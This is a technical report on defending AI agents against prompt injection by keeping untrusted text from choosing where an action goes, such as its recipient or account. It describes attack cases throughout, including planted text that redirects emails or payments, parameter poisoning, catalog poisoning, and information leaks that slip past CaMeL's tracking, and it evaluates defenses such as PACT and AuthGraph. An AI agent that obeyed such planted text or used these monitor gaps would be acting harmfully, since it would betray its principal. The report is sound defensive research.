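# Separating control of where an agent's action goes from influence over what it says

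## The difference between where an action goes and what it says

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can search a mailbox, read a web page, edit a file or send a message on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Much of what an agent reads comes from people the principal has never met, and some of it may contain text meant to take over the agent. One family of defenses allows such text to influence what the agent writes, but is designed to keep it from influencing whom or what the agent's actions reach.

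Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's boss, John Doe. The user has decided that an email will be sent and that John Doe will receive it. The body of the email has to depend on the page, since a summary that didn't would be useless. Whoever wrote the page therefore has some influence over what the email says, but the task doesn't require them to have any influence over who receives it.

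### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes a special syntax in the model's instructions and writes ordinary code that scans the output for that syntax, runs the operation and feeds the result into the next prompt. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of a line that begins "action:search_email", with the search terms in parentheses. Such a request is a tool call. It has a tool name and arguments, and the email task needs two of them:

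- `web.read(page)`
- `email.write(body, "john.doe@company.com")`

The user's request and the text of the page reach the model in the same form. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. If the page contains a sentence asking for the user's last ten emails to be sent to an outside address, the model may write the tool call that sends them. This is prompt injection. As Willison points out, the attacker does not need to write the tool syntax, which a filter could easily remove. The model turns plain language into a tool call.

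The email task adapts an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), in which the agent sends John Doe the day's calendar instead of a summary. In one of the paper's designs, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, with the address filled in and the body left blank. Text planted in the calendar then cannot add a call or change the address, though it can still "arbitrarily alter the body of the email". In the email task, where the agent reads a web page, planted text might make it send John Doe a summary that praises a supplier the page never mentions, or a note announcing the user's resignation, but it could not make the agent send the user's mailbox to a stranger.

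### Older versions of the problem

Security researchers encountered this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The same output would have been harmless in one of the user's own files.

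Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the license it held, with no way to specify which it was using for each file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who holds no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` receives two files that are already open, so it needs access to nothing else. An agent with a general email tool is like `cp`, while an agent whose only email tool writes to John Doe is like `cat`. NCSC explicitly connects prompt injection to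 Hardy's work and recommends thinking of it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

A program can still influence an object after losing direct access to it. Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) separates permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through others. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the password file and Bob may not, but Bob may talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests to the file, Bob has authority to write to it without permission to do so. Alan Karp gives a more everyday example in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread started by Nicol (2026). A visitor to a website has no permission to read the file that holds its home page, but sees the contents because the web server reads the file and displays it.

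The web page in the email task is in Bob's position. It has no permission to call any tool, and whatever authority its author has comes from the agent's behavior. Miller's term "authority" covers power over both the email's recipient and its body, so this report uses two narrower terms. Routing authority is the right to decide which operation takes place and whom or what it reaches. Content influence is the power to shape what the action says or carries, without that right. The defenses in question leave routing authority with the user and allow the page only content influence.

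A stricter policy would prevent the page from influencing either where the action goes or what it says. Kenneth Biba described one in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a 1977 MITRE report for the US Air Force. In his strict integrity policy, every program and data object has an integrity level. A program may read only data at its own level or above, and may modify only data at its own level or below. Biba proved that, under these rules, no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a lower level to a higher one.

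That guarantee is too strong for the email task. If the page has a low level and a message in the user's name has a high one, an agent whose level is low enough to read the page can't write the message. Biba also considered a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the lowest level of any data it has read. The agent could then read the page, but doing so would prevent it from sending the email. Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lose access to objects it needs. Separating the route from the content keeps Biba's rule for the recipient but not for the body.

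### The split stated formally

Write an action as a pair (r, c). The route r consists of the operation and whatever the operation reaches; the content c is what the action says or carries. Let t be the trusted input, here the user's request, and u the untrusted input, here the page. The agent and the software around it compute both parts of the action:

r = R(t, u) and c = C(t, u)

In the strict form of the split, r depends on t alone:

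R(t, u) = R(t, u′) for every t and for any two untrusted inputs u and u′

There is no condition on C. In the email task, the agent would still send one email to John Doe if the page were replaced with a blank one, a different article or a page full of hostile instructions. r also covers whether the operation happens at all, so an agent that some pages can stop from sending the message does not meet the strict form, even if it never writes to anyone else. Because language models sample their output at random, the condition for them has to hold for the probabilities of the possible routes instead of for a single fixed r.

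The strict form is an instance of noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced for systems with many users in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the output to the second group unchanged. The corresponding test for the email task deletes the page and compares the recipient fields. If every possible page yields the same recipient as no page, then all pages yield the same recipient, which is the strict form.

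Many useful tasks cannot meet it. The user might ask the agent to send the summary to whichever of three managers it concerns, and then the right recipient depends on what the page is about. The weaker form allows this. The trusted input fixes an allowed set A(t), and the untrusted input may influence the choice within it:

R(t, u) ∈ A(t) for every t and u

Here A(t) holds three addresses. A page about payroll goes to the finance manager, and a dishonest page could reach the finance manager by posing as one about payroll, but no page can cause an email to a fourth person. If the allowed set has only one member, the weaker form is the same as the strict form, and if it contains every address in the world, the weaker form restricts nothing. Between these extremes, the protection depends mostly on who is in the set. Its size matters less because a choice among k routes conveys at most log₂ k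 bits, or about 1.6 bits for three managers, though the bits add up over repeated actions. A user who asks the agent to write to the contact address printed on the page has deliberately given up the strict form, and the weaker form helps only if something else limits which addresses are allowed.

For most tools, it is less obvious than for email which arguments of a call belong to r and which to c, so sorting them takes some separate work.

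### Willison's two models

Willison's 2023 proposal shows how an agent could satisfy these conditions even though the model that reads the page remains open to injection. The design uses two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. For the email task, the controller fetches the page and stores it as `$VAR1`. The quarantined model summarizes it, and the controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model has received only these two labels, and none of the page's text, when it requests an email with John Doe as the recipient and `$VAR2` as the body. The controller replaces the label with the summary only when it sends the message.

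Willison allows one exception, which matches the weaker form. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and then show it to the privileged model. In the version with three managers, the quarantined model would return "finance", "legal" or "sales", and the privileged model would choose the matching address.

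Hiding untrusted text from the privileged model is not enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a case in which the quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted document, the controller stores it under a label, and the privileged model calls the email tool with that label as a parameter. If the label is in the recipient field, the document's content determines where the email goes, even though the privileged model never read it. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, adds the missing check. According to Willison, it inspects the inputs and outputs of each step so that data passes only to the right places. Working defenses of this kind differ considerably in what they check and when.

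### The general claim, and who the untrusted party is

The defenses so far concern text from outside. The more general claim is that an overseer (any person or system that approves, grades, stops or corrects an agent) who keeps control of r can tolerate an untrusted source of c. This means that once the overseer has fixed r, the harm the action does, L(r, c), stays within acceptable bounds for every c the source could supply. In the weaker form, the same must hold for every r in the allowed set. An email to John Doe may well pass this test if the worst possible body would only be embarrassing, but it is less likely to pass if he pays invoices based on such emails.

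The closest formal precedent rules out influence over content by default. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks. For every location the attacker cares about, either its final value must be the same whatever the attacker does, or the attacker must have been able to write that value there directly. Hardy's compiler fails because the attacker picks the location. A program also fails if the attacker controls only the value, which they call a "value attack" and compare to an attacker's text reaching a trusted database through a web server. They also prove that capabilities prevent the attack on the location but not, in general, the value attack. By this standard, influence over the body of the email is a problem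 too, because whoever wrote the page may be able to write to John Doe, but not from the user's account.

Rajani and colleagues let a programmer exempt code from their definition by marking it as endorsed. This covers cases like the compiler's bill, which is meant to depend on the source file even though the user controls that file. In their terms, the general claim is that an overseer can safely endorse outside influence on c as long as no outside influence on r is endorsed.

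How hard this is depends on who supplies c. A web page is the simplest case, since its text is usually fixed before the agent reads it and the page has no tools of its own. The system can derive r from the principal's request, which is a separate, trusted source. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic failure here as treating text that a tool returns as a trusted instruction.

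When the recipient is another agent, it can reply, adjust its messages to the answers it gets, and call tools itself. Choosing that agent as the recipient of one message does not determine where its own actions go next. Jing and colleagues survey attacks in which one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others, and note that agents may forward, summarize or store each other's messages, which can spread a local failure. The overseer would need to control r at each step of the chain.

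An adviser's content is a recommendation about the route. Suppose the agent suggests which manager should receive the summary and the user always agrees. The user still has the formal right to decide, but the agent may now have the real control over r. The agent's words are c in the action that delivers the advice, and they help to determine r in the action that follows. Willison noticed a small version of this in the dual-model design, where a summary could persuade the user to paste encoded private data into a stranger's website, a transfer the agent could not make itself.

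The hardest case is when the overseer does not trust the model itself. Willison's design assumes the quarantined model may "go rogue at any moment" but relies on the privileged model to turn the user's request into the right tool calls. If the overseer trusts neither model, a clean separation between t and u no longer secures r, because an untrusted model computes the route even from trusted input. A person or ordinary software must then set the recipient, or at least the set of allowed recipients, without relying on the model's judgment. This takes one line of code for an email to a named boss, but in a task with hundreds of tool calls, the overseer may have no way to determine which routes the work requires without relying on the model.

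## Sorting an action's parts and deciding who may set each

To apply the split to a tool call, someone has to decide which arguments belong to the route and which to the content. A simple test is whether changing one argument, with the others held fixed, could make the call affect a different person, account or system, or carry out a different operation. If it could, that argument is part of the route. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) use nearly the same criterion in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, calling an argument "authority-bearing" if a new value could change whom the call acts for, whom or what it reaches, or what it has the power to execute.

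Sorting the arguments leaves open who may set each one. Requiring route arguments to come from the user, while letting content come from anywhere, would rule out many ordinary tasks in which the user knows whom to pay or invite but has to look up the account number or address.

### Six common actions

The table applies the test to six actions. The last column lists the arguments for which the test's answer is unclear, or clear but not much help.

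| Action | Route | Content | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | recipients, including copies | subject, body | attachment |
| Payment | receiving account, paying account | reference note | amount |
| Calendar invitation | participants | title, description | date and time |
| File write | path | text of the file | overwrite setting |
| Database query | database server | none that is always safe | the query itself |
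| Shell command | program, files and network addresses | text that the command only displays | most of the command |

Ameur and colleagues count an email's attachment as authority-bearing because changing it makes the agent release a different file, even if the recipient stays the same. But the agent could also paste the same file into the body, which the test treats as content. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An instruction planted in a log file gets the agent to add the application's environment variables, which can include credentials, to the report. The email still goes to the person the user chose, so protecting secrets takes a separate rule about which information may go to which recipient.

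The amount of a payment is content by this test, since $10,000 reaches the same electricity company as $100. But few users would let an unchecked document set the amount. The test sorts arguments by whom they affect, not by how much damage they can do, so some content also needs a limit. A cap on the amount would keep the worst case acceptable, as the general claim requires. The time of a meeting is a milder example, because a wrong time inconveniences only the people the user meant to invite.

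In a file write, switching on the overwrite setting can turn creating a file into replacing one. The text of the file is content unless another program later runs it as code. A database query mixes route and content in one argument. Changing a name in it may return a different customer's record, and changing a verb can turn a lookup into a deletion. Ameur and colleagues treat the server as authority-bearing and parse the query to block statements that would modify data.

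A shell command is the hardest action to sort into parts. One string specifies the program, the files it touches and any machine it contacts, so almost any edit changes what the command does or where it acts. An overseer can treat the whole string as route, which leaves outside text almost nothing to influence, or replace the shell with narrower tools that have separate arguments. The second option resembles choosing `cat` over `cp` in Miller and Shapiro's example.

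### How PACT checks each argument

PACT, short for Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts, is a monitor that applies this kind of sorting to every tool call before it runs. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give each tool a contract that assigns one of six roles to each argument:

- **target**: a destination, such as a recipient, web address, file path or account
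- **command**: executable code, or a query that changes data
- **credential**: a password, token or key
- **content**: text that the call carries, such as a message body or a report
- **selector**: a value that picks out an object, such as an ID or a filter
- **control**: a setting that changes how the tool behaves, such as overwrite

An argument's name does not always indicate its role. An argument called `query` may be content in a search tool and a command in a tool that modifies a database, so PACT needs a contract for each tool. When the role is unclear, PACT assigns the more restrictive one.

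The contract also sets the minimum trust each argument requires. PACT has four trust levels, which run from trusted constants at the top through the user's instructions and tool output to external content. Every value v that the agent handles carries a record of three things: the set of sources that contributed to it, O(v); its trust level, τ(v); and any obligations, B(v), which are checks the value still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records:

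merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When PACT merges two values, the result keeps every source and outstanding check from both and takes the lower of their trust levels. Unlike Biba's low-water mark policy, which lowers the level of the whole program, PACT lowers only the level of the value, so an agent that has read an untrusted page can still send an email to an address the user supplied.

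Just before a call, the monitor tests three conditions for each argument:

τ(v) ≥ τ_min, O(v) ∩ F = ∅, and B(v) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged

Here τ_min is the minimum trust level, F is the set of sources the contract forbids for that argument, R is the set of checks it requires, and Discharged is the set of checks already completed. If any condition fails, PACT blocks the call. The most precise kind of contract allows an exception when a trusted procedure certifies a value that failed. The certificate applies only to specified roles, and the value keeps its full list of sources.

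In the email task, John Doe's address comes from the user and meets the requirement for a target. The summary depends on the web page, so it has the lowest trust level, but the contract accepts external text as content and the email goes out. If planted text puts a stranger's address in the recipient field, that address has the same low trust level and PACT blocks the call, however the attacker worded the text. The list of forbidden sources matters when a value passes through several tools, because a tool that reformats web text may give its result a higher trust level than the page had, but the page is still recorded as one of the result's sources.

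Fan and colleagues also prove that a monitor that makes only one decision for the whole call must make mistakes on tasks like this. Their flat monitor labels each tool either high or low, and blocks a call if the tool's label is high and any argument falls below a fixed trust level. In a legitimate email, the user supplies the recipient and the page supplies the body. In an attack, the page supplies both. If the email tool's label is high, the monitor blocks both emails, because both bodies come from the page. If the label is low, it allows both. A monitor with separate requirements for the recipient and the body can allow the legitimate email and block the attack.

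The proof is short and depends heavily on the definition of a flat monitor. It is a good argument against making a single decision per call, but it does not show how PACT compares with a particular rival. For example, Fan and colleagues classify CaMeL as a defense that judges whole calls, while Ameur and colleagues describe it as tracking individual values.

PACT's guarantee is also narrower than the strict form of the split, because PACT checks the arguments of a call but not whether the user wanted the call. A page might get the agent to send John Doe a second email that nobody requested, and the recipient would pass the check because his address came from the user.

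### PACT's results

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule with perfect provenance, supplying the correct record for every value. On 17 scenarios covering email, messaging, files, code, calendars and other software interfaces, PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. Their simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. In a separate test, removing the roles from PACT reduced utility (the share of legitimate tasks completed) from 100% to 40%. Keeping the roles but no longer tracking sources across steps reduced security (the share of attacks blocked) from 100% to 80%. Because they built the scenarios around mixed-trust calls and supplied the right labels, these results mainly confirm that the rule works when its inputs are correct.

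For a more realistic test, they used the benchmark AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency or a bank. Its tools run and change the state of the simulation. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. Pairing each goal with every user task in the same setting gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code then checks the result to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The larger, later version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 pairs, so percentages from different papers may not refer to the same attacks.

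Fan and colleagues ran PACT on all 97 user tasks and all 27 attacker goals, using automatically inferred contracts and provenance. The table covers the three models they describe as strongest. On each, both CaMeL and PACT stopped all 27 attacks.

| Model | Utility without defense | Utility with CaMeL | Utility with PACT | Attacks that failed without defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 |
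| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 |

PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL and 4 to 13 points fewer than an undefended agent. These utility figures are more informative than the security figures, because most of the attacks failed even without a defense. A security score of 100% means that PACT stopped one to three attacks that would otherwise have worked. For two weaker models, PACT's security is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its table.

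AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts, so a defense may block them without being robust. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker rewrite an injection repeatedly while learning only whether each version succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected text, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Rewording should not help against PACT, because its check ignores wording, provided the provenance record is correct.

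That record is often wrong. PACT's automatic pipeline assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct provenance to 77.4% on 20 real tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to software. Role errors mostly made PACT block legitimate calls. Fan and colleagues worried most about the pipeline labeling a tool's output as too trustworthy, because every later check relies on that label.

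Systematic sorting errors did much more damage than random ones. When Fan and colleagues assigned wrong roles to half the arguments at random, PACT still blocked 88% of attacks with its additional safety policies on. When they labeled every target as content, it blocked only 40%. Ameur and colleagues' automatic sorting also made errors. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, each of which would skip the strict check. For a small set of tools, it may be better for a person to assign the roles. In a seven-day trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, and the monitor blocked all 13 attacks without blocking any of the 267 legitimate calls.

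### Supplying a value and having the right to choose it

Some of PACT's utility loss may come from tasks in which the user names a destination without giving its address. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says her email address is on her website. In another, the user asks it to pay the bill in a particular file. The email address and the account number are both targets, and the agent has to get them from something it reads.

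*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a transfer to Alice. The user asks the agent to pay Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool supplies the number, but the user has chosen who gets the money. If planted text leads the agent to pay Mallory instead, Mallory's account number also comes from tool output. A check based only on where the number came from cannot tell the two payments apart. In the notation used earlier, R(t, u) depends on the untrusted input in both cases, because the number comes from a lookup. The person to whom the number belongs should stay fixed.

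*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), a study of Android agents, separates three questions that a provenance check can easily merge: which app or document content came from, how the agent derived an argument, and whether the user approved this particular action. For example, an agent can still send content from an approved app to a recipient the user never approved.

Some defenses judge a proposed call by influence instead of provenance. They estimate how strongly outside text affected the call and treat strong influence as a sign of attack. Ahad and colleagues tested whether such a signal can separate authorized calls from unauthorized ones. Their score was modeled on CausalArmor, one of these defenses, which they rebuilt from its published description because its code was not available. To compute the score, they removed the user's request and then each piece of outside text,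 and measured how much support for the call each removal took away. The score compares the user's support with the support from outside text. A lower score means outside text mattered more, which the defense treats as a stronger sign of attack.

The researchers built 24 base cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to Slack and adding a participant to a calendar event. Within each case, they kept the call, its intended effect and the user's permission the same, and changed only whether the user's request or a legitimate tool supplied one required value, such as Alice's account number. For comparison, they made the call unauthorized by changing what it did, such as paying Mallory. These variations produced 96 conditions, but the analysis counts each base case as one observation because its variations are not independent. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B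 computed the scores.

Moving the value from the user to the tool made the authorized call look more like an attack in all 24 cases under both models, lowering the average score by 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Making the call unauthorized lowered the score by a further 0.53 and 0.46 on average, so the signal did contain some information about real violations. But the harmless move had roughly twice the effect on average. It had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama and only 14 with Gemma.

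No threshold on the score separated authorized calls from unauthorized ones. With the threshold low enough to avoid every false alarm, the score caught 12 of 48 unauthorized calls with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. Two complete defenses also had trouble separating the groups. AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to reason about the influential text, distinguished them fairly well when that text agreed with the user, but flagged all 24 authorized and all 24 unauthorized calls when the text contradicted the user. AttriGuard, which tests whether the agent still makes a call when outside text has less control, blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

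These defenses can still be useful. When Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks with contradictory outside text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 2.9% of runs with the defense and 24.3% without it. The matched cases are also artificial, and the researchers supplied the unauthorized calls themselves rather than letting an agent choose them. The audit does show that a call can be under strong outside influence and still be fully authorized, so a system needs a separate record of what the user permitted.

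### Trusted sources that supply the wrong value

An unauthorized value can come from a trusted source as well as from an attacker. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address by mistake. The directory is trusted and nobody has injected anything, but the user never authorized that recipient. The researchers call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized" and note that outdated directories and old email threads can also produce one.

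No rule about sources works well in this case. If the contract accepts recipients only from the user's own words, the agent cannot look up the manager's address, but if it accepts recipients from the directory, it also accepts the legal team's address.

INTENTFLOW compares an argument's value with what the user asked for. A language model turns the request into a list of what the user has authorized, including recipients, file paths and meeting participants. A hand-maintained directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. An authority-bearing argument passes only if its source is acceptable for its role and its value either matches the list or appears in the request. In a test with 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorized values, checking provenance alone stopped none of them. INTENTFLOW stopped them all and still completed all 50 legitimate tasks in the same set.

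On a broader benchmark of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded with provenance alone and 12.0% with INTENTFLOW. With INTENTFLOW, none of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. The 24 successful attacks all changed content, such as the subject of an email or the description of an event, as expected from a system that protects where an action goes but leaves attackers some influence over its content.

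These tests had favorable conditions, since Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct list of authorized values, the correct roles, and labels showing which documents contained injections. INTENTFLOW also depends on its hand-made directories. In one test with 30 legitimate requests to servers, the strict version completed only 14 because it blocked any address it could not match. Asking the user to confirm unclear cases raised this to 28, but the simulated user always answered correctly. The matching rule also has a gap because it accepts any fragment of the user's request, so `ager@company.com` passes if the request contains `manager@company.com`.

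Comparing values only works when someone can list the right value in advance. A user who asks for a flight to a conference does not know the flight's code. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) instead specify which tool may supply each argument. In their system, AuthGraph, a planner writes these rules after seeing only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text cannot influence them. In their example, the flight code must come from the flight search. A hotel listing contains the planted code EVIL-123, and the agent tries to book a flight with it. AuthGraph does not find the code in the flight search results, so it blocks the booking.

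With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced attack success from 39% to 2% but completed only 51% of tasks. AuthGraph does not protect against an attacker who controls the approved source, for example by planting a false result in the flight search. Ameur and colleagues point out that it would also accept the legal team's address if its rules allowed recipients from the company directory, though they did not test this.

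Dora's address fits a rule of this kind because the user named the website where the agent should find it. *ToolFence* (2026) instructs a language model to judge each call, accepting a value from a source the user named only if it really came from there, and denying the call when in doubt. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) addresses a way around such checks, in which a value from a planted instruction may reappear in an ordinary tool result and so look legitimate. Its system, SARA, does not count the repetition as support, so the value still needs independent support from the user's request or authorization.

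### Parameter poisoning

An attacker who knows what the user has asked for may not need to introduce a new action. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study parameter poisoning, their term for attacks that keep the intended tool call but change one of its arguments. For example, a user asks for a transfer to a known payee. The bank's record of the payee is correct, but attacker-controlled text gives a different account number, and the agent uses that one. A defense that looks for unexpected instructions or tools has little to detect, because the agent makes the kind of call the user wanted.

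They built 144 pairs of test cases on top of AgentDojo, each containing a clean and an attacked version of the same task. With no defense, the attack succeeded in 93.06% of cases against an agent running Qwen3.6-27B and in 57.64% against one running GPT-4o. Several existing defenses helped only modestly. Against the Qwen agent, the attack still succeeded in 69.44% of cases with Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognize it, and in 73.61% with AttriGuard.

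Their own defense, AuthorityFlow, decides which sources may establish which facts for the task at hand. It works in three stages:

1. It divides each tool output into passages of uniform trust, so that the bank's own record of a payee is separate from a note that a stranger attached to a transaction. It then records which passages may support which facts for this request, and freezes that record before it examines any proposed argument.
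2. For each argument of a proposed call, it traces the facts the agent relied on and the passages that support them.
3. It accepts the argument only if the passages really support those facts and also have the right to do so under the frozen record.

A hotel review might support an address by mentioning where the hotel is, but still not be an acceptable source for the address in a booking. Dividing a tool's output into passages also covers some attacks that AuthGraph leaves out, because one tool may return reliable and unreliable text together. It does not help if the record treated as reliable is false.

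AuthorityFlow reduced attack success to 9.03% on the Qwen agent and 5.56% on the GPT-4o agent. Utility without an attack fell from 90.28% to 82.64% on the Qwen agent and from 81.94% to 73.61% on the GPT-4o agent. CaMeL reduced attack success on the Qwen agent further, to 0.69%, but completed only 43.75% of clean tasks. In AuthorityFlow's third stage, removing the check that a source has the right to support a fact raised attack success to 62.50%, and removing the check that the source does support the fact raised it to 28.47%.

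Blocking a poisoned call prevents the harm but usually leaves the user's task unfinished. Under attack, the Qwen agent with AuthorityFlow completed 27.08% of tasks. Adding a step that proposes a corrected argument, which must pass the same checks, raised this to 58.33% without increasing attack success.

All of these remedies need the user's request to specify something about the destination, whether a value, a person or a source. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the request specifies. Some give the action and its arguments, some give the action but leave the arguments to outside content, and some leave even the action open, such as doing whatever an email asks. They found that attacks succeeded much more often when the action was left open. Qu and colleagues would count the resulting actions as authorized if the user explicitly delegated trust to the content, but only within the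 scope of that delegation.

Even a request that specifies the action can leave the destination completely open. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, consider a programmer who asks an agent to add a software package for some purpose but doesn't name the package. The name has to come from a public catalog in which anyone can publish. The agent cannot do the task if the rule requires the user to supply the name, but a rule that accepts names from the catalog also accepts an attacker's package. In their tests, one false sentence about a competing package in the attacker's own description was enough to make an undefended agent choose the attacker's package in all 72 cases, though some other models resisted it completely.

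One proposed defense checks whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim, which does not require knowing whether the claim is true. A publisher may describe its own package but may not announce that someone else's has been discontinued, and the catalog already records who publishes each package. Across thirteen further agents, removing sentences that failed this check reduced attack success from 50.7% to 10.3%. False claims that a publisher makes about its own package still pass.

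## Enforcing the split while an agent runs

Rules about which sources may set each argument are of little use unless software enforces them. The software can act before the agent reads anything untrusted, while data moves from one tool to another, or just before a call runs. Acting early gives untrusted text the least influence over where actions go, but the agent has to commit to a plan before it has learned much about the task. Acting late lets the agent adapt, but the software then has to approve or reject a recipient or account number that could have come from almost any source.

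### Fixing the plan before reading

All the designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Their strictest design lets the model choose from a set of predefined actions but never shows it the results. A customer service agent with this design can send a link to the customer's last order, but it can't summarize a page because it never reads one. A looser design, which fixes the list of calls but leaves the message body to be filled in, can handle the email task.

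CaMeL turns the list into a program. Its privileged model converts the user's request into code before any untrusted text arrives. For the email task, the code would look roughly like this:

```
x = web.read(page)
s = LLM("summarize this page", x)
email.write(s, "john.doe@company.com")
```

A special interpreter runs the code and records the sources of each value. The page's text reaches the body through `s`, but the privileged model wrote the address before the program fetched the page. If the code had taken the address from `x`, a policy on the email tool could use the interpreter's record to stop the call.

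This protection works only if the record is complete. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program emails an outsider only if a customer's balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because it would reveal something about the balance. But the program could first set a variable called `rich` to true, change it to false if the balance is low, and then send the email if `rich` is still true. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs. When the balance is high, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so its label doesn't show that it depends on the balance, and CaMeL lets the email through.

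The other leak comes from an ordinary retry loop that runs around the interpreter and tracks nothing. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. Both examples concern secrets, but an untrusted value in place of the balance could similarly influence whether an email is sent.

Garby and colleagues' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value and conversation carries a label and every step of a program passes the labels on. They prove a form of noninterference for it, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Take two runs that differ only in data that must not affect the outcome, such as the page in the email task. Let μ and ν be the probabilities the two runs assign to each protected outcome q. The theorem guarantees a single function ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

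μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q

If both runs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the page has no influence on the outcome. If they sometimes fail to finish, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. So a page may still be able to stop the agent, which the strict form of the split rules out.

The Randori agent writes its own program and rewrites it after errors. Error messages from the real world could carry untrusted text into the next version, so Randori tests its program on an artificial bank account until it works. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

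### Labeling data as it moves

In FIDES, a system from Microsoft, the planning model chooses one call at a time without needing a complete plan in advance, and the software around the model keeps untrusted text from reaching it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how each piece of data is labeled with whether it is trusted and who may read it. As in PACT, combined data takes the lowest trust level of its sources, and only people allowed to read all of those sources may read it.

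When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the data behind a variable name, as Willison's controller does. The email task then takes three calls:

1. `web.read(page)`, whose result the planner sees only as `#web_read_0`
2. `query_llm("Summarize this page", #web_read_0)`, which stores the quarantined model's answer as `#query_llm_0`
3. `email.write(#query_llm_0, "john.doe@company.com")`

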